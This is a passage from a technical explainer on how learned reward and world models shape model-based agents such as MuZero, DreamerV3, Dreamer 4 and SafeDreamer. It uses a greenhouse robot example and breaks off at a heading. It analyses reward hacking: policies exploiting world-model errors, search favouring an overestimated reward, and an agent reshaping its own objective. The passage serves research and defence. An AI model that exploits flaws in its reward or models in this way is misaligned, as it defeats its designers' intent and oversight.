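The fifth condition concerns time. It allows a first step $t$ to add a fixed reward and to shrink the importance of everything that follows, but not to reverse which continuation is better. If $h$ is the rest of the history and $u$ measures how good a history is, then

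$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

with $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. The gardener's preferences break this condition, because after tap water on bed 1 the better continuation is tap water, and after rainwater it is rainwater.

Some safety rules violate independence instead. Suppose the robot may break at most one pot a day on average. Plan A waters 5 beds and breaks 1 pot, and plan B waters 10 and breaks 2, so only A is allowed. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays parked. Plan B now breaks 1 pot and waters 5 beds on average, so it is allowed and beats plan A, which waters only 2.5. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that a limit on average harm can't always be expressed as a single reward. LeCun's weighted sum of costs is a single number, so it can't represent every such limit.

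If preferences satisfy the first four conditions, a reward that can depend on the entire history always exists, because the programmer can set it to the change in $u$ after each step. But an agent may not be able to store or use that much history. Human values require a good deal of it, because whether handing someone $20 is generous, fair or corrupt depends on what both people did and promised beforehand.

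### Stating values and causing them

These theorems concern whether a reward function can state what people value. They assume an agent that finds the best policy for its reward, and Abel and colleagues explicitly set aside how rewards shape learning. A reward function might cause a learner to acquire values that aren't written in the function's code, as Maya's sugar circuit led her to want a bun from a particular bakery.

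The complexity-of-value argument, which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized, holds that people care about many things that don't reduce to a few simple principles, and that leaving out even one could ruin the result. An optimizer with no term for boredom, for example, might fill the future with endless repeats of one pleasant experience. Byrnes's forced-bliss case illustrates the same problem, because a future of pleasure alone would lack the fun, wonder and friendship he also wants. On this view, any page of code that tries to state human values will omit something important, and a powerful optimizer will exploit the omission.

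The usual reply is that the human genome doesn't specify human values either. The genome is small, and only part of it can encode the social circuits. It contains no definition of justice or friendship, but people learn to care about both. Most of the complexity of their values comes from a lifetime of learning and thinking, which an AGI could also do. If so, the reward function might be short enough to write by hand and check, provided it only has to start this process and not describe the outcome.

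The reply is weaker than it seems. The genome works together with a human body, a long childhood, and a culture of people with roughly equal power. Some of the information that shapes human values comes from these, so an AGI's developers would have to reproduce them or find a substitute. Even with all of these, similar brain circuits contribute to compassion in one person and to cruelty or obsession with status in another. Byrnes's years of work on a partial sketch also suggest that a short program can be very hard to find.

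A reward function may also produce values that conflict with it. Byrnes points out that many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, although their innate circuits would reward the drugs strongly. Some people with alcoholism take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, so that their rewards match what they already want. Most people would call that good judgment, but a programmer who had written the original reward function would see an agent changing its objective to suit the goals it had learned.

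## How MuZero plans with a learned copy of the reward

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns to predict the rewards it receives from its environment, as TD-MPC2 does. The search that chooses each move scores plans using these predictions instead of a hand-written reward function.

### What MuZero took out of AlphaZero

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, had the rules of each game built in. Its search used them to work out the next position, list the legal moves and recognize the end of the game, as Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. When an imagined line of play reached checkmate, the search used the true result from the built-in simulator instead of the network's estimate, so a fixed objective scored the plan directly.

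MuZero replaced the rules inside the search with a learned model. Its search can continue past checkmate, and it always uses the network's value estimate, even for a finished game. But the learned model lets MuZero play games without being given their rules. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times the human level, on a scale where random play counts as zero.

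### Three functions and a search tree

The model consists of three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ is the encoder, and $s^0$ is the latent state it produces from past observations. The dynamics function $g$ combines a world model with a reward head. The prediction function $f$ combines a policy, which outputs action probabilities $p$, with a critic, which estimates the value $v$.

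MuZero searches with these functions by growing a tree of imagined actions. Each simulation starts from the present state and follows the tree until it reaches an action that no earlier simulation has tried. At every fork along the way, it takes the action with the highest score:

$$\bar Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $\bar Q$ is the average return from simulations that took that action, rescaled so that the lowest estimate in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1. $P$ is the policy's probability for the action, $N(s,a)$ counts the simulations that have taken it, and $N(s)$ counts those that have taken any action from that state. The constant $c$ is about 1.25. The second term favors actions that have a high probability under the policy and that few simulations have taken so far.

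At the new action, the software runs $g$ and $f$ once each, adds the result to the tree, and updates the averages along the path. For a path of two steps, the return is $r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \gamma^2 v^2$. The greenhouse robot's planner uses the same sum, but in MuZero a network predicts every reward and value. After 800 simulations in a board game or 50 in an Atari game, MuZero picks a real action, usually one that many simulations have taken.

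### The path of the reward

Suppose MuZero eats a pellet in Ms. Pacman and the game awards 10 points. The software stores that reward along with the screen, the action and the results of the search. Later, training retrieves this stretch of play, encodes its first screen and runs the dynamics function for $K = 5$ steps with the actions that MuZero really took. It then reduces the loss

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\, l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \Big] + c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

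The first term compares the real reward $u$ with the predicted reward $r$, starting from the first imagined step. The third pulls the policy toward $\pi$, the search's own distribution over actions, and the last keeps the weights $\theta$ small. The middle term compares the predicted value with a target:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

In Atari, $n$ is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.997, so the target combines ten real rewards with 97 percent of $\nu$, the search's estimate of all later rewards. That estimate includes predicted rewards, so an error in the learned reward can spread into the learned value.

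In board games, the researchers leave out the reward term because the only reward is the final result. The value network learns to predict that result directly from finished games, so a chess-playing MuZero has no separate copy of the reward.

The predicted reward, value and policy all depend on the same chain of latent states, which training adjusts to reduce errors in all three. If the encoder fails to distinguish plastic plants from seedlings, all three predictions can be wrong in the same direction, so agreement between them is poor evidence that a plan is good.

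### One overestimated reward

Suppose the greenhouse robot plans like MuZero and can either water a dry bed, which earns 5 − 1 = 4, or water some plastic plants beside its charger, which earns −1. The network correctly predicts the reward for the dry bed but predicts 3 for the plastic plants. The value of what comes afterward is higher for the plastic plants because it is useful for the robot to end up near its charger. Assume the network estimates this later value accurately for both options.

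| Branch | True reward | Predicted reward | Value afterward | Total in the search (γ = 0.9) | Total with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dry bed | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 + 4.5 = 8.5 | 8.5 |
| B: plastic plants | −1 | 3 | 7 | 3 + 6.3 = 9.3 | 5.3 |

Branch A is better by 3.2, but the search scores B higher by 0.8.

The policy offers some protection. Say it gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, and that estimates in the tree range from 4.5 to 12.5, so the rescaled returns are 0.5 and 0.6. After nine simulations, six through A and three through B, the selection scores are

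$$A:\; 0.5 + 1.25 \times 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.875 \qquad B:\; 0.6 + 1.25 \times 0.3 \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 0.881$$

The tenth simulation goes to B. If the estimates stay where they are, B receives 22 of the first 50 simulations but about 585 of the first 800. With a short search, the robot will probably still water the real bed. A longer search gives the policy less influence and the mistaken reward more, so extra computation makes the decision worse. (In a real search, deeper simulations would also keep changing the estimates.)

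### When experience corrects the error

If the robot waters the plastic plants during training, the environment returns −1, and training on the reward loss lowers the prediction from 3. Once the prediction falls below 2.2, branch A ranks first again. Search helps correct the error because it sends the robot toward overestimated rewards, where the robot gathers evidence against them.

An underestimate can last much longer. If the network wrongly predicts −4 for watering a new kind of bed, the search will avoid those beds, and the training data won't include the real reward unless the robot waters one by chance. MuZero chooses some actions at random, but this isn't always enough. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to get through a long series of jumps and ladders before scoring any points. Human testers averaged 4,753 points.

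Some overestimates also go uncorrected. A reward predicted four steps ahead can influence the robot's first step, but if the robot then replans and goes elsewhere, it never observes that the reward is missing. And if the developers stop training before they release the robot, watering plastic plants every day won't change its reward prediction.

More experience makes the problem worse if the reward function itself is wrong. Spraying the moisture probe does earn 4 points, so more data will only make the network better at predicting a reward that the programmers never meant to give.

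### A model that only has to get values right

MuZero's loss trains the model to predict reward, value and policy, but not the next screen. The latent state only has to support accurate predictions of those three quantities, and Schrittwieser and colleagues write that it has "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of such models in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns numbers to states, one step of lookahead gives

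$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, v(s') \,\right]$$

A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if it produces the same result as the environment for every pair of them. Suppose an action leaves the robot in one of two places with equal probability, and one function assigns them values of 4 and 6. A model that always predicts a single imaginary place with a value of 5 matches the environment's average. But if the set also includes a function that assigns 0 and 10 to the real places and 2 to the imaginary one, the environment's average is still 5 while the model's is 2, so the model is no longer value equivalent. Grimm and colleagues prove that once the sets include enough policies and functions, only a perfect model qualifies.

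A looser standard requires only that the model give the correct long-run value for each policy. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues show in *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) that many different models can meet this standard for every policy, and that planning with any of them gives the best policy for the real environment. One model in the paper represents a grid of rooms and allows diagonal moves that are impossible in the real grid, but its values are correct because the errors cancel out.

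But they connect MuZero's loss to this standard only for the agent's current policy, while the guarantee about planning requires correct values for every deterministic policy. Planning involves evaluating alternatives to the current policy, and the guarantee does not extend to those.

A value-equivalent model doesn't have to represent anything that never affected the reward, so its latent state may lack the information needed by a safety term that a programmer adds later. The same problem can occur with a frozen encoder. Replacing the reward code also wouldn't change the search until the networks had learned from new rewards.

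### What the learned model gets wrong

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) looked for these gaps. They trained a MuZero model with a latent state of only four numbers on a simple task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They traced one successful run in two ways, by encoding each real observation and by encoding only the first and using the model to predict the later latent states. The two paths should have coincided, but nothing in MuZero's loss keeps them together, and the predicted one moved into a completely different region of the latent space.

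In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured the effect on planning. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play Breakout, then compared the returns each agent's model predicted with the real ones. Errors were close to zero for very short action sequences but grew steadily with length, even when the actions came from the agent's own policy and the sequence stayed within the 5 or 10 steps used in training.

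They also ranked every possible sequence of actions, eight steps long for the pole task and four for the other two, by how likely the agent was to take it, and found larger errors for less likely sequences. Models from early in training were also bad at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in the pole and spacecraft tasks. So even when a search with such a model finds a much better policy, it may not rate that policy as better.

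To test the model alone, He and colleagues removed the policy's guidance from the search and replaced the value network with random imagined play. This search "fails completely" in the spacecraft task and Breakout, and works only partly in the pole task. With the policy's guidance, the search stayed closer to familiar actions, for which the model's predictions were better. MuZero may therefore work well partly because its policy keeps the search away from plans that the model can't evaluate accurately.

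In Go, however, MuZero kept pace with AlphaZero's perfect simulator even when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it up to 10 seconds per move instead of the 0.1 seconds used in training. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained an extra network to turn latent states back into pictures, and found that imagined boards in Go stayed recognizable for longer than imagined screens in Atari games, where small moving objects such as balls and ghosts blurred or vanished. In Go, some predicted values were too high and others too low, so averaging over many simulations canceled much of the error.

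Averaging did not reduce the error in Pong, where the values seemed to be off in a consistent direction. The predicted rewards also had regular spikes of error, because the model predicted points at slightly the wrong moments. Pong is easy enough that these errors did no harm. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, however, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. This fits the greenhouse example, though Guei and colleagues did not separate errors in reward from errors in value.

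### Successors, and a test with true rewards

Later versions have mostly improved the model or the search. EfficientZero adds a loss term that keeps imagined latent states close to encoded ones, which addresses the drift that de Vries and colleagues found. Stochastic MuZero lets the model represent chance. *TransZero* (2025) uses a transformer, the network behind most language models, to expand many parts of the tree in parallel. Neither these three nor TD-MPC2 gives its search the true reward function. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) still describes the design as a search over predicted latent states and rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as deliberately wrong about whatever doesn't affect value.

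In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) argue that adding chance to the model creates a new problem. Suppose the greenhouse hose is equally likely to connect, worth 10, or jam, worth 0. In training, the model may simulate a jam when the stored record shows a connection. MuZero's loss compares the two anyway, and over many examples this pulls the value of both outcomes toward 5. Voelcker and colleagues prove that this kind of error can occur even if the model is perfect. They recommend a corrected loss for the model and a separate, standard one for the value.

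One experiment gives some idea of what true rewards would add. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested trained MuZero agents on a range of games and control tasks. With the learned model, searching before each move raised scores by 7.4 percentage points over using the policy alone. But a very large search of 625 simulations left scores 4.7 points below the usual setting. The researchers then replaced the model with the real simulator, so that imagined moves led to true states and true rewards. The typical gain across all the tasks was only about 2 points, but Ms. Pacman scores more than doubled with 625 simulations, partly because the simulator revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again.

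They also tried a breadth-first search, which examines every action in turn without favoring those the policy makes more likely. Scores collapsed, even with the real simulator. This search relied on only one learned part, the value network, which was apparently unreliable for actions the agent rarely took. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, looking one step ahead at all five actions and choosing the one with the highest value worked much worse than following the policy without search.

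## How Dreamer trains a policy on predicted reward

MuZero uses its learned reward predictions every time it chooses a move. Dreamer, a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, uses such predictions only in training. It trains a policy inside its world model, and that policy then acts without search.

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, DreamerV3. It learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and it outscored MuZero on Atari games with a fraction of the computing power. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a training curriculum. Getting a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and requires obtaining 11 other items first, including planks, a furnace and an iron pickaxe. The agent's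 whole reward function is +1 the first time it obtains each of the 12 items, −0.01 for each heart of health it loses and +0.01 for each heart it regains.

### The world model and the reward head

DreamerV3's latent state has two parts, $h_t$ and $z_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t) \qquad \hat r_t \sim p(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

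The first part is a running memory, which would let the greenhouse robot keep track of a dry bed after turning away from it. The second part describes the present moment, and the encoder computes it from the memory and the camera image $x_t$. An imagined step has no image, so the model predicts $\hat z_t$ from the memory alone. The last function is the reward head. Two more networks reconstruct the image and predict whether the episode continues.

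Training on stored experience reduces the errors in the reconstructed image, the predicted reward and the predicted continuation, and pulls the guess $\hat z_t$ and the encoder's $z_t$ closer together. Hafner and his co-workers tested which errors matter most for the latent state by blocking either the image errors or the reward and value errors from shaping it. Performance depended mainly on the image errors. MuZero's latent state only has to support predictions of reward, value and policy, so Dreamer's is more likely to contain things that never affected the reward, such as where the gardener is standing.

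### Practice in imagination

Each practice run starts from the latent state of a stored moment. The policy, which the Dreamer papers call the actor, picks an action. The world model predicts the next latent state, the reward head predicts a reward, and the cycle repeats up to a horizon of 16 steps. In Minecraft that is less than a second of play, so nearly all the predicted value of pursuing a diamond has to come from the critic's estimate of reward beyond the horizon.

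The software then works backward through the run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes the return from each step as

$$R_t = \hat r_t + \gamma \big[ (1-\lambda)\, V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R_{t+1} \big]$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the next latent state and $V$ is the critic. The number $\lambda$, 0.95 in the textbook's code, sets how much the return relies on further imagined steps instead of the critic's immediate estimate. At the end of the run, the critic's estimate takes the place of $R_{t+1}$.

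Suppose DreamerV3 controls the greenhouse robot and makes the same mistake about the plastic plants, predicting a reward of 3 for watering them instead of −1. It imagines watering them and then driving on, and predicts a reward of −1 for driving. The critic values the state after watering at 7 and the state after driving at 8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return for driving is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, and the return for watering is 3 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 7 + 0.95 × 6.2), or about 8.6.

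Training compares this return of 8.6 with the critic's estimate for the starting state, say 7.5. Because the return is higher, the policy becomes more likely to water plastic plants. With the true reward of −1, the return would have been 4.6, and the same training step would have made the policy less likely to water them.

The critic learns from the same imagined returns. It also learns, with a smaller weight, from returns that use the real rewards in the stored experience, which helps where rewards are hard to predict. The policy learns only from imagined returns. But DreamerV3 keeps acting in the real environment while it trains, so real rewards would soon correct errors in the reward head, as they can with MuZero.

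### Acting without an objective

To act, DreamerV3 computes the current latent state with its encoder and memory, then samples an action from the policy "without lookahead" and without scoring it first. Deleting the reward head, the critic and the hand-written reward function from a finished agent would not change its behavior.

LeCun's planner would apply its guardrails to every new plan, whereas a safety term in Dreamer can affect behavior only by changing the policy during training. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy trained this way can also keep biases from its imagined experience after it stops using the world model.

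### Dreamer 4 and recorded play

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) set a harder version of the diamond task. Their agent, Dreamer 4, had to learn entirely from recordings, as a robot might need to, because letting a half-trained robot practice in the physical world can be slow and unsafe. The recordings contained 2,541 hours of Minecraft played by people OpenAI had paid, along with their mouse and keyboard actions.

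The data also included a log of events, such as a player crafting a tool. The researchers used this log to label the recordings with yes-or-no rewards for 20 tasks, including mining iron ore and crafting a furnace. The hand-written part of the objective is therefore a set of rules for turning logged events into rewards, which the researchers applied before practice began.

First, a world model with 2 billion weights, including its encoder, learns to predict the video. Next, the researchers add a policy that imitates the players and a reward head that learns to predict the labels. Finally, the policy practices on imagined video, where the reward head supplies every reward. In this phase the main network stays frozen, and only the policy and the critic change.

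The researchers tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes, using a fixed list of subgoals that began with ten logs and ended with diamonds. Practice in imagination raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9 to 29.0 percent. The agent found diamonds in 0.7 percent of episodes, while the imitating policy found none. Practice made little difference to the easier items, which the agent already obtained in about 90 percent of episodes or more.

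Several features of the design guard against overoptimistic predictions. The task description can influence the predicted actions and rewards but not the predicted video. Otherwise, the world model might learn that players with the task "mine diamonds" tend to find diamonds, and then predict diamonds whatever the agent did. Half of the training data consists of clips in which a player completes one of the tasks, and the researchers excluded these clips from the video-prediction training to avoid "optimistic generations". A penalty keeps the policy close to the one trained by imitation. Practice uses only whether an imagined action did better or worse than expected, so a large overestimate of reward changes the policy no more than a slight one.

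Dreamer 4 lacks DreamerV3's correction from real experience. If it learned in imagination to water plastic plants, it would receive no real reward of −1 until someone collected new data.

Work on Dreamer's successors in 2026 has mostly focused on the world model. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) replaces image reconstruction with the prediction of internal representations. In *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models*, Wong (2026) has the agent explore many latent states in parallel, which raised scores in a simulated game of tag by 4.5 percent and cut their variance by 28 percent. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests three recent Dreamer-type world models, all of which still predict reward with a learned head.

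### Changing the reward after training

An objective that is really separate from the rest of an agent should be easy to replace. Suppose the gardener wants the beds to dry out and changes the reward for watering from 4 to −6. This table lists what each design would have to relearn.

| Part | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | Plan2Explore | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and world model | Can stay if past experience covers the new task | Probably need more training | Can stay | Stay |
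| Reward head | Relearn | Relearn | Learn for the first time | Has none |
| Critic | Relearn | Relearn | Learn for the first time | Has none |
| Policy | Relearn | Relearn | Learn for the first time | Has none |

DreamerV3's policy never uses the reward head when it acts, so even if the reward head were retrained perfectly, the robot would keep watering until the policy had trained on the new rewards.

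TD-MPC2 still plans before each action, so a new reward head would affect it immediately, but only over the few steps it looks ahead. In the earlier example, the robot could water two beds now or recharge first. With the new reward head and the old critic, watering scores −6 − 5.4 + 0.81 = −10.59, and recharging still scores 8.63. The robot stops watering at once, but it drives to the charger to prepare for more watering because the old critic assigns a value of 13 to having a full battery beside two dry beds.

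TD-MPC2's world model also depends more on the task. Errors in predicted reward and value help shape its latent state, and it never reconstructs images. In the version that learns many tasks, every network, including the encoder and the world model, receives a label for the current task, whereas Dreamer 4 keeps the task out of its video predictions. Hansen and colleagues trained one agent on 70 tasks and then retrained all of it on each of ten new ones. After 20,000 steps, it scored about twice as high as an agent trained from scratch. Much of what it had learned was reusable, but the experiment didn't test replacing only the reward.

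Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, came closer to such a test. Their agent, Plan2Explore, first explores without any task. Five small networks predict what the encoder will produce next, and the agent seeks out situations where they disagree. The exploration reward is the variance of their predictions:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( \mu_k - \bar\mu \right)^2$$

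Here $\mu_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, $\bar\mu$ is the average prediction, and $K$, the number of networks, is 5. If each network predicts a single number, predictions of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give a reward of 2.5, and five identical predictions give a reward of zero. As the agent gathers experience of a place, the networks' predictions converge and the place stops being rewarding.

The researchers supply a reward function only at this point. The software uses it to label the stored experience, trains a reward head on the labels, and trains a new critic and policy in imagination, without further contact with the environment. On many of the simulated control tasks, the resulting policy performed nearly as well as an early Dreamer agent that had received the task's rewards throughout. This procedure needs a reward function that can score stored experience, so if the reward comes from a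 gardener pressing a button, the gardener would have to watch recordings of all of it.

Sekar and colleagues also gave Dreamer the reward for making a simulated cheetah run forward, then used the data it had collected to teach it to run backward and flip in both directions. It did about as badly on these tasks as an agent that had explored at random, while Plan2Explore did well on all of them. This suggests that Dreamer's world model depends on the task it was trained for, although *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* describes it as task-agnostic. The old reward determined which experiences the model had to learn from, and changing the reward function does not supply the missing ones.

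### Policies that exploit the model's errors

Training in imagination rewards a policy for whatever the world model predicts will succeed. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap had a person try 16 building and crafting tasks inside several learned copies of Minecraft. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4's world model but only 5 in the larger version of Oasis, a rival model. After someone placed a few blocks in Oasis, it often generated large structures that nobody had built. A policy trained to build walls in Oasis could therefore learn to place a few blocks and wait for the rest to appear.

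*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem precisely. Let $J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the real world and $J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi)$ its expected return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal T}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi)$$

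Both comparisons use the true reward function, so a perfect objective module would not prevent this. The paper proves that, for policies that can change over time, a model that ranks some policies above others must either match the true ranking exactly or reverse at least one pair. The proof doesn't show that the reversal would affect training, since the reversed pair could be two bad policies that no training run would ever produce. Limiting how far ahead the agent looks can guarantee a looser form of safety.

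A learned reward head adds a second source of error. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, with LeCun as a co-author, put a limit on the gap between a policy's real return $J$ and its imagined return $\hat J$:

$$|J - \hat J| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \left( \varepsilon_{\text{rew}} + \frac{\gamma k L_r}{1 - \gamma k L_f}\, \varepsilon_{\text{dyn}} \right)$$

$\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ are the largest errors in the predicted reward and the predicted next state. $L_r$ and $L_f$ measure how sharply the reward and the next state can change when their inputs change slightly. $k$ is 1 plus the same measure for the policy, and the formula holds only if $\gamma k L_f$ is below 1. With DreamerV3's $\gamma$ of 0.997, the fraction in front multiplies the reward error by about 333. A reward head that predicts 0.01 too much at every step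 could therefore inflate a return by 3.3, more than the reward for three Minecraft milestones.

In 525 numerical tests, the limit was typically about 65 times larger than the real gap. But those tests measured the gap for a given policy, whereas training searches for policies with high imagined returns, which are more likely to have large gaps. Timor and colleagues also prove that random errors in the reward average out over many imagined runs, but a consistent bias does not.

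Direct measurements of exploitation are harder to find, but one is reassuring. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares the predicted and actual returns of an agent that plans with a learned model, on a task where the agent swings a two-part pendulum upright. The differences were small across three trained agents, each tested for ten episodes. The paper attributes this to the short planning horizon and perhaps to replanning at every step, and warns that models of other environments may be less accurate.

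Plan2Explore treats disagreement between networks as a bonus, but it can also serve as a warning. MOPO, which Wang and colleagues list among the defenses, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward where its model is uncertain. Suppose five reward heads predict 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for watering the plastic plants. The average is 3 and the variance is 2.5, so a penalty of twice the variance lowers the score to −2. If all five heads predict 3, the penalty is zero and the mistaken score stays at 3. This could easily happen when the heads learn from the same data.

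New experience can correct mistakes that all the networks share. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which trains robot policies inside a video model and then feeds each updated policy's behavior back into the model. This is done repeatedly because a fixed model fails most often in situations that only a changed policy reaches.

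### SafeDreamer's separate cost head

All the agents above combine everything they value into one reward. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added a second signal, a cost for events such as collisions. A cost head and a cost critic learn to predict it from the same latent state that the reward head uses. The agent tries to maximize reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit $b$:

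$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\lambda_p \ge 0}\; J^R(\pi) - \lambda_p \left( J^C(\pi) - b \right)$$

The multiplier $\lambda_p$ is an adjustable penalty per unit of cost. In the earlier guardrail example, speeding past the gardener gained 15 points. If speeding counts as 1 unit of cost, the robot speeds when the multiplier is 10. If the measured cost then exceeds the limit, the multiplier rises, and once it passes 15, speeding loses more points than it gains. A fixed penalty would have stayed at 10. But the multiplier rises only after the robot has broken the limit, and a new task in which speeding gains 25 points could start the process again.

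Some versions of SafeDreamer plan before each action, and one only runs a trained policy. The planners discard any plan whose predicted cost is over the limit, and if too few remain, they favor plans with the lowest predicted cost. This rule is close to the hard constraint that LeCun's guardrails might need.

Huang and colleagues tested the agents on five simulated tasks in which a robot sees through a camera and must reach or push things without hitting obstacles. After 2 million training steps, the version without a planner earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safe agent built on Dreamer, with 94.3 percent less safety cost. Several older methods could not reach zero cost on some tasks, even though a robot could do so by standing still. The planners earned more reward where obstacles moved, but the trained policy did better at pushing a box because it learned to wedge the robot's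 head into a gap in the box, which the planners rarely did.

The second head keeps danger separate from reward, so designers can limit it and check whether the agent stays within the limit. But it is not an independent check on the world model, because if the encoder fails to capture the gardener behind a trellis, neither head has the information it needs. Huang and colleagues found that the size of the latent state and the quality of image reconstruction strongly affected how far costs fell.

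Someone still has to write the cost function, which came with the simulator in these tests. The cost head has to learn from examples of the events it should predict. A simulated robot can collect these examples by crashing, but a greenhouse robot would need recordings or a simulation of people getting hurt.

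## Policies distilled from planning

Dreamer trains its policy on imagined rewards. A policy can also learn by copying a planner's choices, which is how AlphaZero learns and how LeCun proposes to turn slow planning into quick habits. A greenhouse robot with such a policy wouldn't have to compare plans every time it passed a dry bed. But like Dreamer's policy, this one chooses actions without using the objective module. How well the robot's behavior fits the objective therefore depends on how closely the policy copies the planner, and on whether anyone has changed the objective since the policy was trained.

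### From search counts to training targets

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) call the general method expert iteration. The expert is a search that finds a good action for one state at a time. The apprentice is a policy network that learns to imitate the expert and generalizes to states the expert never searched. The improved apprentice then guides the next round of searches, which makes the expert stronger. Progress stops when the search no longer improves on the apprentice's choices, or when the apprentice can't copy the expert any more closely. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same loop to language models.

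AlphaZero is the best-known example. Its search tries some moves more often than others, and each move's share of the simulations becomes the policy's training target, $\pi$. When the game ends, the rules determine the result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, train the network to reduce the loss

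$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $v$ is the network's estimate of the result, $p_a$ is the policy's probability for move $a$, and the last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. If $v$ was 0.2 in a game the program later won, the first term is 0.8² = 0.64, and training raises $v$.

The fixed objective, which in chess is the rule for who has won, appears in this formula only as $z$, which is not in the policy's term. The objective affects the policy mainly through the search. Game results train the value estimates, the value estimates guide the search, and the search's counts train the policy.

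The greenhouse robot that planned like MuZero illustrates one update. Its policy gave the dry bed a probability of 0.7 and the plastic plants 0.3. Because of an overestimated reward, the search then used about 585 of its 800 simulations on the plants. The network computes a raw score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. One step of gradient descent on the policy term changes each score by the target probability minus the current probability, times the step size, which is 1 here.

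| | Dry bed | Plastic plants |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Simulations | 215 | 585 |
| Target | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Change in raw score | −0.43 | +0.43 |
| Policy after | 0.496 | 0.504 |

The policy now slightly favors the plastic plants. (Real training takes much smaller steps, so it needs many examples to get this far.) The next search will start from the new probabilities and give the plants even more simulations. The mistake is now in the policy as well as the reward head, so correcting the reward head alone would not remove it.

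LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, calls his version compiling Mode 2 into Mode 1. The agent first plans a low-cost sequence of actions. Training then adjusts the policy $A$ to produce each planned action $a[t]$ from the state $s[t]$ where the plan uses it, by reducing

$$\sum_t D\big(a[t],\, A(s[t])\big)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two actions. AlphaZero's target is a distribution over moves, but LeCun's is a single plan, so his policy would not learn how close the second-best option came. The trained policy can supply a first draft for the planner or act alone. When it acts alone, the cost module may still score the current state and store the result for later training, but no guardrail checks the action first.

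### How much of a search a policy absorbs

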